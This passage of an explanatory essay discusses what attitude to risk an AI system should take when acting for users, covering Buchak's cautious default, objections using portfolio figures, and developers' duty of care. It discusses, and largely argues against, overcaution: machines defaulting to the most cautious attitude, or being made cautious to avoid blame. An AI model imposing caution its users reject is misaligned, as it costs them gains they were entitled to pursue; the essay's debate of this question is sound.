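*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* explains why this dispute matters. If people value or dislike risks in themselves, the ordinary reasons for respecting their goals also apply to their attitude to risk. If an attitude to risk is only a strategy, it might be no more important than a habit of picking the left of two identical lettuces, which a friend doing the shopping could ignore. It might also be a trait that matters to the person's identity, but even a cautious person may be happy for an adviser to be bolder than they are. How much risk a person takes and how much they want taken for them are separate questions, so a machine could simply ask about the second.

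### Defaulting to caution

Often a machine doesn't know its user's attitude to risk, so it has nothing to copy. For such cases, Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude until one learns the person's own, an idea that Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss. She gives the example of a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to drive them without seatbelts, but doesn't need permission to get the belts repaired and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to travel without them.

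Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A client whose adviser is too cautious loses the chance of future income, which has the same kind of value as the savings the adviser protects. Treating the loss of savings as more important is already risk averse, so it can't settle whether the adviser should be risk averse for this client.

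The portfolio example shows what the default could cost. Suppose a machine has to choose one portfolio for 100 clients with $100,000 each. All accept the 6% forecast, but 99 have a γ of 1.5 and one has a γ of 4.5. If the machine follows the most cautious client, it puts a third of everyone's money in stocks. Compared with a portfolio entirely in stocks, this saves the cautious client the equivalent of $4,000 a year and costs the other 99 the equivalent of about $1,330 a year each, or $132,000 in total.

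Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how we compare people's complaints. If we add them up, the default is a very bad choice. If we compare them one at a time, the cautious client's complaint about the bolder portfolio is three times as large as anyone's complaint about the default. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) argues that making a risky choice for one person is closely related to distributing benefits and burdens among several people.

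In an earlier version of this idea, the several people are one person's possible future selves, and concern for the worst-off self leads to caution. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* raises the difficulty that this argument would seem to justify caution even when the person's attitude to risk is known, because the worst-off future self is just as badly off then. But Buchak's principle requires deferring to a known attitude.

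The default also depends heavily on which attitudes count as "within reason". If a γ of 10 is reasonable, the default share in stocks falls to 15%. The realist then loses about $735 a year and a client with a γ of 1.5 loses about $2,170. Because losses are larger when a machine is too bold than when it is too cautious by the same factor, it makes sense for the machine to lean somewhat towards caution, but this doesn't justify adopting the most cautious attitude anyone could reasonably hold.

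Caution can also be the wrong default for people in serious trouble. Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that it is sometimes permissible to take a greater risk for someone else even when a safer option has a higher expected value. This is easiest to justify when the person is vulnerable and has only bad options. Suppose a client has $60,000 and needs $80,000 in a year for an operation. If a machine puts all the money in stocks, the client has about a 9% chance of reaching $80,000, but if it protects their savings by putting only a third in stocks, they have practically no chance.

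Some philosophers have used the default to argue for caution in decisions that mainly affect future people. They have even concluded that preventing human extinction is less desirable than it seems, because humanity's survival carries large risks of its own. Mogensen objects to this use of the default in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*.

People don't seem to follow a single rule when they choose for others. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites a meta-analysis that found a shift towards caution in some settings and towards risk in others. Language models don't follow a single rule either, so the default attitude to risk a user gets depends on which model they use.

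### What developers owe their users

A company that chooses a default makes risky decisions for people it will never meet. The law requires manufacturers to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injuries, a principle that British judges set out in *Donoghue v Stevenson* in 1932. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that AI developers have a similar moral duty of care. A developer who releases a machine knowing that it takes unreasonable risks is reckless, like someone who drives with brakes they know to be faulty. A developer who never tests the machine is negligent, like a driver who never has the brakes checked.

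The duty of care doesn't determine how cautious a default should be, because people disagree about what counts as harm. If only bad outcomes harm users, a cautious machine is usually safer. But if a machine also harms users by acting on an attitude to risk that they reject, a developer can fail in this duty by making it too cautious. Developers also have their own feelings about risk. The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks it is reasonable to choose more cautiously for someone than that person would, because the chooser will feel responsible if things go badly. But when a company makes a machine cautious to avoid blame, that isn't always in its customers' interest.

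Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend that developers test machines with different attitudes to risk and publish the results in a form that users can compare. For a travel assistant, the results might include the share of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. Developers should also consider not offering extreme options, such as a financial assistant that puts all of a user's money into lottery tickets.

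Giving users a choice transfers some of the responsibility to them, but only if they have enough time and information to make it. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, and only the test driver faced charges. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from this case that a user who has to approve a machine's plan at the last second hasn't really endorsed it. Similarly, an investor who clicks "aggressive" without seeing the possible 44% loss has hardly agreed to that risk.

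A default also does less damage if the machine soon replaces it with something better. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, the machine could tell the user that this outcome had a 20% chance and ask whether they still want the machine to make decisions like that one. They expect the answer to reveal more about the user's attitude to risk than a rating of the result would.
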